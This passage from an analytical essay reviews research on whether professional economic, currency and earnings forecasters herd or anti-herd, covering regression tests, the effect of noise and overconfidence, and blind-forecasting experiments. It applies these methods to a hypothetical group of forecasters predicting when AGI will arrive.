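Clements ran the tests on growth and inflation forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, using surveys up to 2013. He tested each forecaster separately and required at least ten forecasts, which left about 150 people for each forecast horizon. The table gives the share of forecasters with a statistically significant result, as a range across horizons.

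| Test | Verdict | Inflation | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions, current consensus | Herding | 74–79% | 62–74% |
| Revisions, lagged consensus | Herding | 57–67% | 34–59% |
| Forecast errors | Anti-herding | 58–66% | 30–58% |

Hardly any forecasters had a significant result in the other direction on any of these tests. S was also above 0.5 for more than 80% of inflation forecasters and more than 70% of growth forecasters. Taken at face value, these results would mean that a large share of the economists both copied one another and exaggerated their differences.

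Clements also adapted Gallo and colleagues' regression into a test that noise does not distort. Noise lowers the weight on a forecaster's own last forecast and raises the weight on the consensus by the same amount, so he tested whether the two weights still added up to one. Their sum differed significantly from one for only 13% to 20% of forecasters, compared with about 5% expected by chance. He took this as a sign that the economists were not herding and that most of their differences were noise, but added that imperfect information could also explain the results.

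But this test can miss ordinary herding. Suppose an economist moves a fifth of the way to the consensus every quarter because she wants to fit in. She puts a weight of 0.8 on her own forecast and 0.2 on the consensus. These also add up to one, so she passes the test. Clements is right that the evidence for herding in these surveys is "far from compelling", but he has less reason to conclude that there was none.

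His results help explain why earlier research was so divided. Of the 20 studies of economic and business forecasters he lists, seven reported herding, ten reported anti-herding or extreme forecasts made for publicity, and three had mixed results or found neither. Several of the anti-herding studies used S, which noise raises above 0.5. At least some of the disagreement may therefore come from the choice of test rather than from differences between the forecasters.

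### Nine currencies

Allayioti and Garratt found a similar contradiction in exchange-rate forecasts, in a 2026 working paper for the European Central Bank. They ran the revision test separately for each forecaster, currency and horizon. With the current consensus, 86% of cases suggested herding. With the lagged consensus, the figure fell to 44%. (Elsewhere in the paper they give 89% and 46%.)

Their tests of forecast errors pointed to anti-herding more often than herding. Their overall figures were 31% for anti-herding and 18% for herding, but their detailed results, averaged over currencies and horizons, show anti-herding in about half of cases and herding in less than 2%. S was also above 0.5 for about 77% of forecasters.

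The fall from 86% to 44% suggests that much of the apparent herding came from using a consensus that forecasters could not yet see. But the lagged consensus was also very old. The survey collects forecasts one, three, six and twelve months ahead, so not every survey includes a forecast for a given month. For the June exchange rate, Allayioti and Garratt compared a forecaster's March and May forecasts. The current consensus was from March, and the lagged one was from December. A strategist who copied her colleagues' April views might show no sign of following their December views, so the lagged test could have missed some real herding.

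When Allayioti and Garratt combined the forecasters for each currency, however, the lagged consensus again gave strong signs of herding, with values of b between −0.83 and −0.91. This result is probably less informative than it looks, because their method for combining forecasters adjusts for whatever moves them all together in a given month. The lagged consensus is the same number for everyone in that month, so the adjustment largely removes it. That leaves each forecaster's distance from her colleagues' current average, which brings back the problem the lag was meant to solve.

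They also checked whether other influences on forecasts could explain the results by adding measures of economic and political uncertainty, market volatility, inflation expectations and several common predictors of exchange rates. The revision results changed little. With the lagged consensus, the share of one-month cases that suggested herding stayed between about 44% and 55%, whichever measure they added.

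This makes it less likely that general uncertainty caused the apparent herding, but it does little to rule out noise. Most of these measures are the same for every forecaster in a given month, so they can't capture one person's slip. An index of political risk also can't show how each forecaster interpreted an election or a central bank's announcement.

Allayioti and Garratt find no robust evidence of herding. They conclude that forecasters differ mostly because of noise and differing views, with some tendency to anti-herd. They argue that currency strategists have good reason to stand out, since they compete for clients and a distinctive forecast that proves right can build their reputation. That is plausible, but the tests would give much the same results if the strategists' forecasts were merely noisy.

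### What a valid revision test must control for

For a test to be valid, researchers need to establish what each forecaster had seen. To test whether she used old information properly, they should use a consensus that was available before her earlier forecast. To test whether she reacted to a new consensus, they need to know when she saw it and separate her reaction from the effects of anything else that happened between her two forecasts. Studies of timing try to do this by comparing forecasters who could have seen a particular forecast with others who could not.

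The test also has to account for how much the news itself changed each person's forecast. Recording that a demonstration took place on Monday is not enough, because the same news can change forecasts by different amounts. Ideally, researchers would have a forecast that each person made after hearing the news but before seeing anyone else's new date.

Noise is easier to measure. Researchers could ask people for the same forecast twice, a short time apart, with no relevant news in between. If the answers vary enough to produce a b of −0.25 without any copying, and the actual b is −0.45, the remaining −0.20 needs another explanation. People might remember and repeat their first answer, though, which would make the noise look smaller than it is.

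Even a forecaster who moves because of the consensus may simply be learning from it. Reslow (2019), in *Inefficient Use of Competitors' Forecasts?*, found that forecasters of growth and inflation made too little use of their competitors' published forecasts. Many would apparently have been more accurate if they had used them more. To separate learning from a wish to conform, researchers would have to check whether forecasters moved further towards the consensus than its accuracy justified. That check requires outcomes, so the revision test loses its main advantage for AGI forecasts.

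## Do forecasters give shared news too much weight?

A wish to agree with others can change how forecasters respond to public news even before anyone publishes a new date. Everyone in the field watched Monday's recording, so a forecaster can use it to guess roughly where the others will move, much better than she could from her private evidence. If she wants her date to be close to theirs, she should give the recording more weight than its quality justifies, whereas a forecaster who wants to stand out should give it less and rely more on her private evidence.

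Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, turned this idea into a test. In their model, each forecaster chooses the forecast that minimizes the expected value of

(forecast − outcome)² − λ × (forecast − average forecast)²

If λ is zero, the forecaster cares only about accuracy. A positive λ rewards distance from the average forecast, as a contest does, and a negative λ penalizes it.

When reporting honestly, the three forecasters in separate offices gave the recording a weight of 2/3 and their private evidence a weight of 1/6. Those weights become 4/7 and 2/7 with a λ of 0.5, and 12/17 and 2/17 with a λ of −0.5. Forecasters can make these adjustments without seeing anyone else's new date, because each only has to anticipate how the others will react.

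### What the signs mean

Once the outcome is known, researchers can look for these distortions by fitting

forecast error = a + β₁ × revision + β₂ × (public signal − previous forecast)

The part in brackets is the surprise in the public signal. The recording pointed to 2033 and the forecasters had expected 2045, so the surprise was −12 years.

For honest forecasters who judge their evidence correctly, β₁ and β₂ are both zero. They knew their own revision and the surprise when they reported, so they would already have used any pattern that could improve their forecasts. A negative β₁ means forecasters react too strongly to their private evidence. A positive β₂ means they give the public signal too little weight relative to their private evidence, and a negative β₂ means they give it too much, as herding forecasters would.

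The table shows the results the regression would give if the week were repeated thousands of times. Forecasters in the last row exaggerate all news by the same proportion and ignore what anyone else says.

| Forecasters | Weight on recording | Weight on private evidence | Average move | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.67 | 0.17 | 8.0 years earlier | 0 | 0 |
| Want to match others | 0.71 | 0.12 | 8.5 years earlier | +0.42 | −0.33 |
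| Want to stand out | 0.57 | 0.29 | 6.9 years earlier | −0.42 | +0.33 |
| Overreact to all news | 0.80 | 0.20 | 9.6 years earlier | −0.17 | 0 |

Here the wish to match others adds only half a year to the joint shift, while overreaction to the news adds 1.6 years. A shift that seems too large for the news is therefore weak evidence of herding, even if we knew how large it should have been.

### Economists seem to underweight the consensus

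Gemmi and Valchev applied the test to forecasts of 15 economic and financial variables from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. They used the average forecast from the previous survey as the public signal, which forecasters could first see when they filled in the next survey.

For economic growth three quarters ahead, β₁ was −0.34 and β₂ was 0.57. Suppose two economists raise their forecasts by the same amount, but one had previously been a percentage point below the survey average and the other had been level with it. Growth would tend to exceed the first economist's new forecast by 0.57 points more than the second's, so the first should have paid more attention to the average.

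β₂ was positive and statistically significant for all 15 variables, ranging from 0.44 to 0.93. β₁ was significantly negative for 12. The economists therefore looked like forecasters who want to stand out, which agrees with the anti-herding that S usually finds. Gemmi and Valchev (2026), in *Biased surveys*, the journal version of the paper, report the same general pattern.

But random slips can also produce this pattern. When Elena mistakenly published 2.5% instead of 2.0%, her revision was +0.5 and her error was −0.5. When she went back to 2.0% the next quarter, her revision and the surprise in the old consensus were both −0.5, and her error was zero. If all differences between forecasters were slips like hers, β₁ would be −1 and β₂ would be +1.

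Gemmi and Valchev respond to a related concern by removing outliers more strictly, which barely changes their results. This removes large slips but leaves small ones in the data. For the two kinds of government spending in the survey, β₁ was about −0.84 and β₂ about 0.92, close to what slips alone would produce. Slips probably aren't the whole explanation, though, because in this simple case they would make the two coefficients equal in size, and β₂ was the larger for every variable.

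### How often do most forecasters move the same way?

In their summary statistics, Gemmi and Valchev also report the share of quarters in which fewer than 80% of forecasters revised in the same direction. Subtracting that share from one gives the share in which at least 80% did, which shows how unusual joint shifts are.

| Variable | Quarters in which at least 80% revised the same way |
|---|---|
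| Federal government spending | 7% |
| GDP price inflation | 15% |
| Economic growth | 26% |
| Unemployment rate | 34% |
| Three-month Treasury rate | 41% |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | 45% |

Even over a whole quarter, fewer than four fifths of the forecasters usually shifted their forecasts in the same direction. They agreed most often about interest rates, which anyone can look up at any moment. We would expect this if shared news causes joint shifts, but a market rate would also give herding forecasters an obvious number to gather around.

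Most of these quarters had no single event as dominant as Monday's demonstration. All twenty AGI forecasters moved the same way within a week, which suggests that something strongly influenced them all, but that influence could have been either the recording or the first few people who reacted to it.

### The average can underreact while individuals overreact

Two well-known results about this survey seem to contradict each other. *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2015) found that when the average forecast rises, the outcome tends to be even higher, so the average hasn't moved far enough. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) found that when an individual forecaster raises her forecast, the outcome tends to be lower than her new forecast, so she has moved too far.

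Broer and Kohlhas (2024), in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, found that the average forecast of US inflation from 1970 to 2020 moved too little, while the individual forecasts behind it moved too much. For each percentage point of revision, the average forecast fell short by another 1.12 points, and individual forecasts overshot by 0.20 points.

The two results are compatible because private errors cancel out in an average. Suppose there was no recording, AGI will arrive in 2035, and each of many forecasters has only her old forecast of 2045 and some equally reliable private evidence. Her evidence is noisy, so she correctly gives it a weight of one half. Across the group, the evidence averages 2035, but the average forecast moves only to 2040, half as far as the group's combined evidence would justify.

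Suppose they all give their private evidence too much weight, at two thirds. A forecaster whose evidence pointed to 2025 says 2031.7 instead of 2035, her best estimate. Over many such cases, individuals overshoot by a quarter of each revision. But the average forecast moves only to 2038.3, still more than three years short.

The average may also keep moving. If honest forecasters each received a second, equally good piece of private evidence a month later, the average would move from 2040 to about 2038. An observer might think the second move was slow followers catching up with the leaders, even though nobody had looked at anyone else's forecast.

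Misleading public news partly hides this underreaction because it pushes the average forecast in the wrong direction. Gemmi and Valchev removed this effect by comparing each forecaster's revision with the average revision in the same quarter, which cancelled out whatever affected everyone equally. They estimated that forecasters gave new information an average weight of about 0.5, compared with 0.75 under Coibion and Gorodnichenko's method. They concluded that common noise matters about as much as noise in individual forecasters' information.

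This comparison is nearly the same as the revision test for herding toward the current consensus. A forecaster who starts one point below the average tends to revise upward by half a point more than the others. Under the revision test, that extra half point counts as herding, while Gemmi and Valchev attribute it to everyone responding to news from different starting points. Errors that fade between forecasts would add to this extra revision under either interpretation.

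### Wanting to stand out, or trusting oneself too much?

Bordalo and colleagues explain overreaction with a psychological theory, diagnostic expectations, in which people exaggerate the probability of whatever the latest news has made more likely. In its simple form, the theory applies equally to all news, so β₂ should be zero, as in the last row of the first table. Gemmi and Valchev find positive values of β₂, which is evidence against this simple form.

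Overconfidence is harder to rule out. Suppose one of the three forecasters thinks that her private evidence is typically off by about seven years, when it is really off by ten. Under Bayes' rule, she should then give the recording a weight of 4/7 and her own evidence 2/7. A forecaster with a λ of 0.5 uses the same weights, so the two would publish the same date whenever they had the same evidence, and no regression on their forecasts could reveal which of them was sincere.

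Gemmi and Valchev chose the staff of the Federal Reserve as forecasters who have no reason to stand out. The staff prepare forecasts for internal policy meetings, and the Fed releases them only after five years. β₂ was not significant for 8 of the 11 variables. The exceptions were the two kinds of government spending and consumer price inflation. For inflation, β₂ was 1.11, higher than any value in the survey, but Gemmi and Valchev overlook this exception in their text.

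The contrast is clear for some variables, such as industrial production, where β₂ was 0.79 among the economists and 0.01 at the Fed, with a standard error of 0.14. For economic growth it was 0.57 among the economists and 0.22 at the Fed, but the Fed figure has a standard error of 0.18, so the true difference could be small. The Fed staff also share their information and settle on a single forecast, which should remove many slips and some individual overconfidence. This may explain their better use of public news as much as the lack of an audience does.

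Another objection is that the survey doesn't publish forecasters' names, so they have little to gain by standing out. Gemmi and Valchev reply that forecasters send in figures they have already prepared for clients. When the European Central Bank asked participants in its own survey, over 90% in 2008 and over 80% in 2013 said they used their latest available forecast. This is good evidence against the objection, but it also counts against using anonymity to explain why Lamont's finding that older economists made more radical forecasts didn't hold up in the Philadelphia survey. That proposed explanation fails if forecasters send the same numbers everywhere.

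Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, used a better measure of public news. The survey form shows the latest official figure for each variable next to the space for the forecast, so a forecaster can hardly miss it. Her surprise is the difference between that figure and the forecast she made of it a quarter earlier.

For 14 variables, they used these surprises to divide each revision into a part due to the official figures, a part due to the forecaster's earlier belief, and a remainder. Forecasters underreacted to the official figures in most cases and almost always overreacted to the remainder. Forecasters also stuck too closely to their earlier beliefs.

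The remainder seems to be mostly private evidence. When Adam and colleagues replaced each person's remainder with the group's average remainder, the forecasts became much more accurate, as one would expect if averaging removed private noise. They reproduced all the main patterns by assuming that forecasters report honestly but think their private evidence is two to five times less noisy than it is. They don't rule out that forecasters want to stand out.

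A randomized trial supports the overconfidence explanation, at least outside the forecasting profession. *Overconfident forecasters and the impact of inflation information* (Natoli and Sonti, 2026) uses a survey of Italian firms in which randomly chosen managers received the latest inflation figure before making their forecasts. The average forecast of these managers underreacted less, and individual managers overreacted less. Overconfidence in private information fit the results better than several other psychological theories. The managers were not competing for forecasting clients, so they had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

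Chen and Jiang concluded that incentives matter more for earnings analysts, because the analysts deviated further from the efficient weights when they had more to gain or less to lose by doing so. Both explanations seem plausible for economists' forecasts, and the evidence doesn't clearly favor either.

### Can forecasters overreact to the consensus as well?

Broer and Kohlhas argue that economists sometimes overreact to public information, rather than consistently underreacting. They tested whether inflation forecast errors depended on the level of a public signal, such as the previous survey's average forecast. When this average was one percentage point higher, inflation came in 0.19 points lower relative to the forecasts, so the forecasters seemed to overreact to it. They also overreacted to the last inflation figure, but underreacted to changes in unemployment and the exchange rate.

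Gemmi and Valchev object that the level of a signal isn't the same as the news in it. A forecaster who had already predicted 3% learns nothing from a consensus of 3%. When Gemmi and Valchev replaced the level with the surprise, meaning the gap between the signal and the forecaster's earlier forecast, the coefficient became positive for every variable. Broer and Kohlhas's method gave both positive and negative coefficients on the same data.

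An invented example shows how both findings can be true of the same forecasts.

| Last consensus | Forecaster's last forecast | New forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5% | 5.3% | 5.8% | +0.5 |
| 6% | 7% | 6.7% | 5.8% | −0.9 |
| 2% | 1% | 1.3% | 2.2% | +0.9 |
| 2% | 3% | 2.7% | 2.2% | −0.5 |

The errors averaged −0.2 when the consensus was 6% and +0.2 when it was 2%. As a group, the forecasters followed the consensus too far up and too far down, which Broer and Kohlhas would call overreaction. But within each pair, the forecaster who had been below the consensus stayed too low and the one who had been above it stayed too high, which Gemmi and Valchev would call underreaction.

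Broer and Kohlhas's test remains a valid check on whether forecasters use public information efficiently, because an efficient forecaster's errors shouldn't depend on anything she knew at the time, including the level of the consensus. They say they did not try to estimate the weight forecasters give to any particular signal. Gemmi and Valchev's version is more useful for detecting herding because it compares how forecasters use public and private information.

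Broer and Kohlhas attribute their mixed results to forecasters' overconfidence that their own information is better than other people's. This has two opposite effects on how they treat a consensus. They dismiss it because they think it rests on poor information. But they also expect poorly informed people to respond little to news, so when the consensus moves, they infer that the news must have been very big. Someone who thinks AGI forecasters rarely change their minds could make the same mistake when the median moves from 2036 to 2033.

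### How much of the disagreement is real?

If economists exaggerate their differences, they disagree less than surveys suggest. Gemmi and Valchev estimated what forecasters really believed by fitting their model to 13 of the variables, which gave an average λ of about 0.7. For economic growth, the variance of these beliefs was 44% of the variance of the published forecasts, so the typical gap between forecasters' beliefs was about a third smaller than the gap between their forecasts. The share was 6% for GDP price inflation and below 50% for 12 of the 13 variables.

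These estimates assume that forecasters exaggerate on purpose. If they are overconfident instead, they believe what they publish, and the disagreement is real.

Exaggeration, whatever its cause, can make the average forecast more accurate. An average of honest forecasts gives shared news too much weight, and forecasters who underweight that news partly correct for this. In the example, a λ of 0.5 raises the typical error of an individual forecast from 4.1 to 4.3 years but lowers the error of the average of twenty forecasts from 3.7 to 3.3 years. Herding makes the average less accurate, because if all twenty forecasters give the recording too much weight, anything misleading in it distorts their average more.

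### Forecasts that include a range

Many forecasters give a range of dates or a full probability distribution, which contains more information than a single date. *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts* (Jia, Keppo and Satopää, 2023) shows that forecasters who herd report distributions that are too wide and centered too close together.

The consultant's case shows why a forecaster who publishes a date other than the one he expects might also publish a wider range. He expects AGI in 2040, give or take ten years, but publishes 2035. His typical error measured from 2035 is √(10² + 5²), or about 11.2 years, so he has to widen his published range if he wants it to cover the outcome as often as it should.

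Good public evidence, by contrast, can also make forecasts more accurate. The recording brought the three honest forecasters' dates together and reduced each one's typical error from ten years to about four. So if dates converge after a demonstration but the forecasters' ranges stay wide, herding becomes a somewhat more likely explanation. But news can also leave honest forecasters less certain, for example if a demonstration convinces them that AGI will come either very soon or only after a long delay.

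### What the test would need

Gemmi and Valchev's regression explains forecast errors, so it requires known outcomes. It also requires a numerical measure of the surprise in the public news. Economists have one whenever a statistical agency publishes a figure they had forecast. A recording of an AI system provides no such number, and researchers who assigned one would be relying on their own interpretation of the evidence they wanted to test.

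Forecasters could avoid this problem by predicting how the next system will score on a fixed set of tasks. The gap between each forecaster's prediction and the score would measure that forecaster's surprise. But one event wouldn't be enough. If all twenty forecasters had made the same prediction, their surprises would be identical, and researchers couldn't estimate β₂. Even if the predictions had differed, the misleading part of the evidence would affect all twenty errors at once, so researchers would need many demonstrations and many outcomes to average it out.

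Like S, the regression can't detect people who copy for good reasons. Both coefficients would be zero for the three forecasters who relied on Anna's date, just as they would be if those forecasters had watched the recording themselves.

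## What do timing and experiments show about influence?

To detect people who copy for good reasons, researchers need to know who could have seen whose forecast before revising. Some have tried to infer this from analysts' publication dates. Others have run experiments that control what each forecaster sees.

### Forecasts a day apart

Cohn and Juergens studied sequences of three earnings forecasts for the same company in *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other's Forecasts?* (2014). Analyst A makes a forecast, analyst B makes one, and then A revises hers. In their example, A forecasts earnings of $1.00 a share, B forecasts $1.10, and A revises to $1.03, closing 30% of the 10-cent gap.

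A may have revised her forecast because of B's, or both may have reacted to news that came out after A's first forecast. If the company announced a big order between the two forecasts, B's would include it, and A's would not until she revised. Less news comes out in one day than in thirty, so Cohn and Juergens measured how the share of the gap that A closed varied with the number of days between the first two forecasts, then extrapolated to zero days. At zero days, B can't have had any common news that A lacked, so they attribute whatever share A still closes to B's influence.

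The researchers had 247,032 sequences of forecasts from US analysts between 1983 and 2009, with at most 60 days between the first two forecasts. In nearly a third of these sequences, B made another forecast before A revised, and the researchers handled these cases in three ways.

| If B forecast again before A revised | Average share of gap closed | Share closed at zero days | Added per day |
|---|---|---|---|
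| Use A's next revision | 0.396 | 0.316 | 0.006 |
| Count A as not having moved | 0.287 | 0.216 | 0.005 |
| Leave the sequence out | 0.438 | 0.364 | 0.005 |

By the first method, A closes about 32% of the gap if B forecasts immediately after her, and about 38% if B forecasts ten days later. At that rate, it would take more than 50 days of common news to move A as far towards B as B's forecast does. Cohn and Juergens conclude that influence accounts for 75% to 83% of analysts' movement towards one another.

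Influence in this sense includes rational learning, since one analyst may follow another because the other is usually well informed. The study found no sign that analysts followed one another to protect their careers. Inexperienced analysts closed about as much of the gap as experienced ones, and being easily influenced did not predict an analyst's career outcomes. The study does not establish whether influence improves forecasts.

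### What could look like influence

The method fails if news tends to come out between forecasts that are close together. Suppose one of the twenty AGI forecasters publishes 2036 on Monday morning, the demonstration takes place at noon, and a colleague publishes 2033 that evening. On Tuesday, the first forecaster watches the recording and moves to 2033. The first two forecasts were only hours apart, so the method would attribute the whole move to the colleague's influence.

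Cohn and Juergens argue this should be rare, because a big event usually prompts both analysts to forecast after it. When they left out forecasts made within five days of a quarterly earnings announcement, the share closed at zero days was still 0.307. Their assumption seems reasonable for ordinary company news, but not for a week dominated by one event.

News that comes out after B's forecast is a bigger problem, and the method does not remove it. Suppose B hears from a supplier that a closed factory has reopened, and raises his forecast to $1.10. Two weeks later, the company announces the reopening, and A closes the whole gap between their forecasts by raising hers to $1.10 without having looked at his.

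Later public news could explain a lot of the apparent influence. If two analysts have equally good private evidence, the truth will on average lie halfway between their forecasts. An analyst who learned the truth before revising would therefore close half the gap, on average, even if she ignored her colleague. If public news moved her 60% of the way to the truth, she would close 30% of the gap, which is about what Cohn and Juergens found. Analysts in their data typically took about 70 days to revise, so they had plenty of time to learn from other sources.

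Later news could also explain a result that puzzled Cohn and Juergens. Analysts who were usually more optimistic than the consensus seemed to be both less influential and more easily influenced. If later news tends to show that the optimists' forecasts were too high, they will lower them towards their colleagues' forecasts, and their colleagues will have no reason to raise theirs.

Other results do suggest real influence. When no other analyst had forecast between B's forecast and A's revision, which probably means that A revised sooner, the share closed at zero days was still 0.261. The share was also higher in 1992–2000 (0.346) than in 1983–1991 (0.281). New databases and the internet may explain the increase, because they made it much easier in the 1990s for analysts to see one another's forecasts quickly. But if influence explained most of the movement, one might expect a larger increase.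 Analysts probably influenced one another, but perhaps by much less than the headline figures suggest.

### Who looked before forecasting?

For *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) worked with Estimize, a website where anyone can forecast companies' quarterly earnings. About a third of the users they studied were financial professionals, and many of the others were students or worked in technology. Each company had a page showing the current Estimize consensus and every user's forecast, and Da and Huang had the site's record of who opened it.

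Da and Huang analyzed 38,115 forecasts made between March 2012 and March 2015 for 2,147 earnings announcements. They counted a user as having looked at other people's forecasts if she had the page open for more than five seconds before forecasting. Using a method adapted from Chen and Jiang, they estimated that users who hadn't looked gave their private evidence about 1.7 times the right weight, while those who had looked gave it about 1.2 times. On this evidence, looking brought users closer to the right weight. Da and Huang call this influence herding, but they use the word for any positive weight on other people's forecasts, including the weight implied by Bayes' rule.

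Users who looked were also more accurate, by about 0.7 cents a share, or 0.3 cents after allowing for differences between users. But when Da and Huang averaged each group's forecasts for each company, the average from users who hadn't looked was closer to actual earnings 59% of the time.

Part of this advantage may come from averaging more forecasts. On average, only about 36% of the forecasts for a company came from people who had looked, so the other group usually had more forecasts, and larger averages tend to be more accurate. The consensus was also off by 3.8 cents more when everyone had looked than when nobody had, but people may look more often when a company is hard to predict. The difference was only about 0.8 cents when measured against Wall Street's error for the same company.

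People choose whether to look at others' forecasts. Someone who knows little about a company has more reason to look, and she would probably have made a different forecast from a well-informed user even if she hadn't seen any others.

### Hiding forecasts at random

In 2015, Da, Huang and Estimize ran an experiment to get around this problem. For randomly chosen companies, they hid the Estimize consensus and all individual forecasts from randomly chosen users. They matched each blind forecast with the one closest in time from a user who could see this information, and dropped pairs whose forecasts were more than 24 hours apart. That left 103 earnings announcements with at least 15 pairs each.

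Random hiding deals with the reflection problem because it changes what forecasters see of one another without changing the news. If a company announces a big order, blind users hear about it too. Any systematic difference between the two groups must therefore come from seeing the forecasts. In Anna's case, an experimenter could hide her date from some of the forecasters. If they had all watched the recording, hiding her date would make no difference. If only Anna had watched it, those who couldn't see her date would stay much closer to 2045 than those who could.

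In the Estimize experiment, users who could see other forecasts gave less weight to their private evidence. Their forecasts were 11% less spread out and slightly more accurate, by about 0.2 cents. But the consensus of users who could not see other forecasts was more accurate for 62 of the 103 announcements. Da and Huang put the probability of such a result by chance at less than 1 in 10,000. A simple count of wins puts it at about 1 in 40, which is still fairly good evidence but much weaker.

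The experiment measured only the effect of seeing other Estimize users' forecasts. Blind users could still see the Wall Street consensus, so a blind user who copied it would have counted as independent.

### How can better forecasts make a worse average?

Suppose a company is about to report earnings of 100 cents a share. Omar forecasts first, then Lucy, then Wen. In the second column, Lucy averages her own estimate with Omar's forecast, and Wen averages hers with the consensus of the two forecasts before her.

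| | Blind forecast | Forecast after seeing earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Omar | 106 | 106 |
| Lucy | 92 | 99 |
| Wen | 99 | 100.75 |
| Average | 99 | 101.9 |

Seeing earlier forecasts made Lucy and Wen more accurate and Omar no less accurate, but the error of the average forecast rose from 1 cent to 1.9 cents. Omar's and Lucy's errors had nearly cancelled out when the forecasts were blind. Once earlier forecasts were visible, Omar's evidence affected all three forecasts, and its weight in the average rose from a third to 62.5%.

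Da and Huang explain this with an identity that holds for any set of forecasts:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the forecasts − variance of the forecasts

In the example, this is 33.7 − 32.7 = 1.0 for the blind forecasts and 12.5 − 8.8 = 3.7 for the visible ones. Seeing the earlier forecasts reduced the individual errors but reduced the differences between them by more.

The Estimize records suggest that early mistakes did spread in this way. Da and Huang identified influential users partly by how often others viewed their forecasts. When these users forecast above the consensus early on, the consensus tended to rise later. If the company's stock had fallen on the day of their forecast, which suggests that their optimism was misplaced, the final consensus tended to be less accurate.

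### The pilot and the switch

In an earlier pilot for 13 companies, users first made a blind forecast, then saw everyone else's and could revise their own. Half of them revised within ten minutes, which left little time for news to come out. In an analysis of 104 of these forecasts, users moved on average about 53% of the way to the consensus they had just seen.

This is similar to Cohn and Juergens's measure, but with almost no delay. The pilot is good evidence that seeing other people's forecasts changed what users published. Correcting slips on a second look would also tend to bring users closer to the consensus of those forecasts, even if they learned nothing about them. But it should have moved users towards the Wall Street consensus too, which had been visible all along, and Da and Huang found no significant movement towards it.

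Its evidence about accuracy is weaker. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies, less accurate for two, and equally accurate for one. Greenbaum (2019), in *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds*, quotes the Estimize blog as calling the blind data "unequivocally better". But the difference was half a cent or less for all but two companies, and for Apple it was a hundredth of a cent. The blind forecasts' advantage for the ten companies totals about 3.2 cents. The revised forecasts' advantage for the other two totals about the same, because they did much better for the drug company Gilead. Averaged over all 13 companies, the two sets were equally accurate.

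In November 2015, Estimize began hiding other people's forecasts from all its users until they had made their own. Da and Huang compared 1,641 companies before and after the change. The Estimize consensus was more accurate than Wall Street's 56.7% of the time before and 64.1% after. The improvement was smaller, from 62.4% to 66.7%, for companies with more than 30 forecasts. These results suggest that hiding forecasts helped, but other things may have changed over the same period, including who used the site and how accurate Wall Street was.

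Blind forecasting can test for influence and may also reduce it. It seems to make the group's average more accurate but individual forecasts less accurate, so it is more useful to someone who wants to know what the group thinks than to someone who relies on a single forecaster. A site can serve both by letting people revise their blind forecasts and keeping the original and revised versions. But blind forecasting does not reduce common noise, such as the error caused by a misleading recording that everyone has watched.

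### Telling economists what their colleagues expect

Estimize users are mostly amateurs, who might be easier to sway than experts. Dräger, Gründler and Potrafke (2025), in *Peer Effects in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran an experiment on economists in 135 countries during the 2022 inflation surge. In late May and early June, 615 of them answered questions about inflation, including what rate they expected in their country that year. A few days later, another 1,206 answered the same questions. Before answering, some randomly chosen experts in this second group saw the average forecast from their part of the world, others saw the world average of about 12%, and others saw no number.

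Experts who had seen the regional average gave inflation forecasts about 0.17 percentage points higher for each extra point in that average. The average was 15.1% in Eastern Europe and 6.4% in Western Europe, so this would raise forecasts in Eastern Europe by about 1.5 points relative to those in Western Europe.

But this figure may not measure the effect of seeing the average. An expert in a country with high inflation will forecast high inflation whether or not she sees her region's average, which will often be high for the same reason. To separate the effect of seeing the average from the effect of local inflation, the regression would also have to include the regional average for experts who didn't see it, but the published equation includes it only for those who did. Dräger and colleagues control for each expert's view of conditions in her country and, in some versions, for the country's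 income and broad location, but these controls probably remove only part of the bias.

They made better use of the random assignment in another comparison, measuring how far each forecast was from the average for its region. Experts who had seen that average ended up closer to it than those who had seen the world average or nothing. So seeing what colleagues expected does seem to have influenced these economists, although the size of the effect is uncertain.

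Dräger and colleagues asked the experts again three months later, without showing anyone new numbers. The estimated effect was then about 40% of its original size, which suggests that the experts had not simply repeated a number they had just read. But this estimate is imprecise and comes from the same kind of regression.

Experts may have learned something useful from seeing the regional average forecast. The average error, as a percentage of the expert's own forecast, was 27.3% among those who had seen it and 39.3% in the control group. But the error was lower still, at 22.8%, among experts who had seen only what share of their regional colleagues considered low inflation the top economic priority. That share is unlikely to be a better guide to inflation than an inflation forecast, so chance or a few extreme forecasts may explain part of these differences.

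### Following the consensus without a reputation to protect

In these experiments, forecasters could follow others to learn from them or to avoid standing out. Forecasters have much less reason to worry about standing out in a monthly German survey run by the ZEW research institute in Mannheim, because ZEW publishes the average but never the individual answers. It asks several hundred financial professionals whether stock markets will rise, fall or stay the same over the next six months.

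*Higher-Order Beliefs Among Professional Stock Market Forecasters*, by Rangvid, Schmeling and Schrimpf, uses data on 453 forecasters from 1991 to 2008 to test whether they were influenced by what they expected the consensus to be. The previous month's published consensus serves as a stand-in for that expectation. When it rose by two standard deviations, a forecaster became 13.84 percentage points more likely to predict that the US market would rise, a large difference given that the usual likelihood was 38.9%.

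Rangvid and colleagues argue that the explanation can't be reputation, because nobody can judge a forecaster whose answers are secret. But some forecasters may send the survey the same predictions they give to clients, so reputation may still play some part. Rangvid and colleagues suggest that forecasters were thinking about what other investors believed. The economist John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers find prettiest. If many investors expect prices to rise, their buying may push prices up even if they are wrong about the companies, which gives forecasters a reason to follow their opinions.

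This motive would apply much less to a forecast of when AGI will arrive, because the date doesn't depend much on what forecasters expect. But the survey shows that forecasters can have reasons other than reputation to care about the consensus.

It is less clear that the consensus caused the forecasts. Nobody varied the consensus at random, and each month's six-month forecast covers five of the same months as the previous one. If news in March makes everyone optimistic until September, April's forecasts will resemble March's consensus even if no forecaster has read it. Rangvid and colleagues controlled for each forecaster's previous answer and several other influences on stock market expectations, but they couldn't control for everything forecasters had heard.

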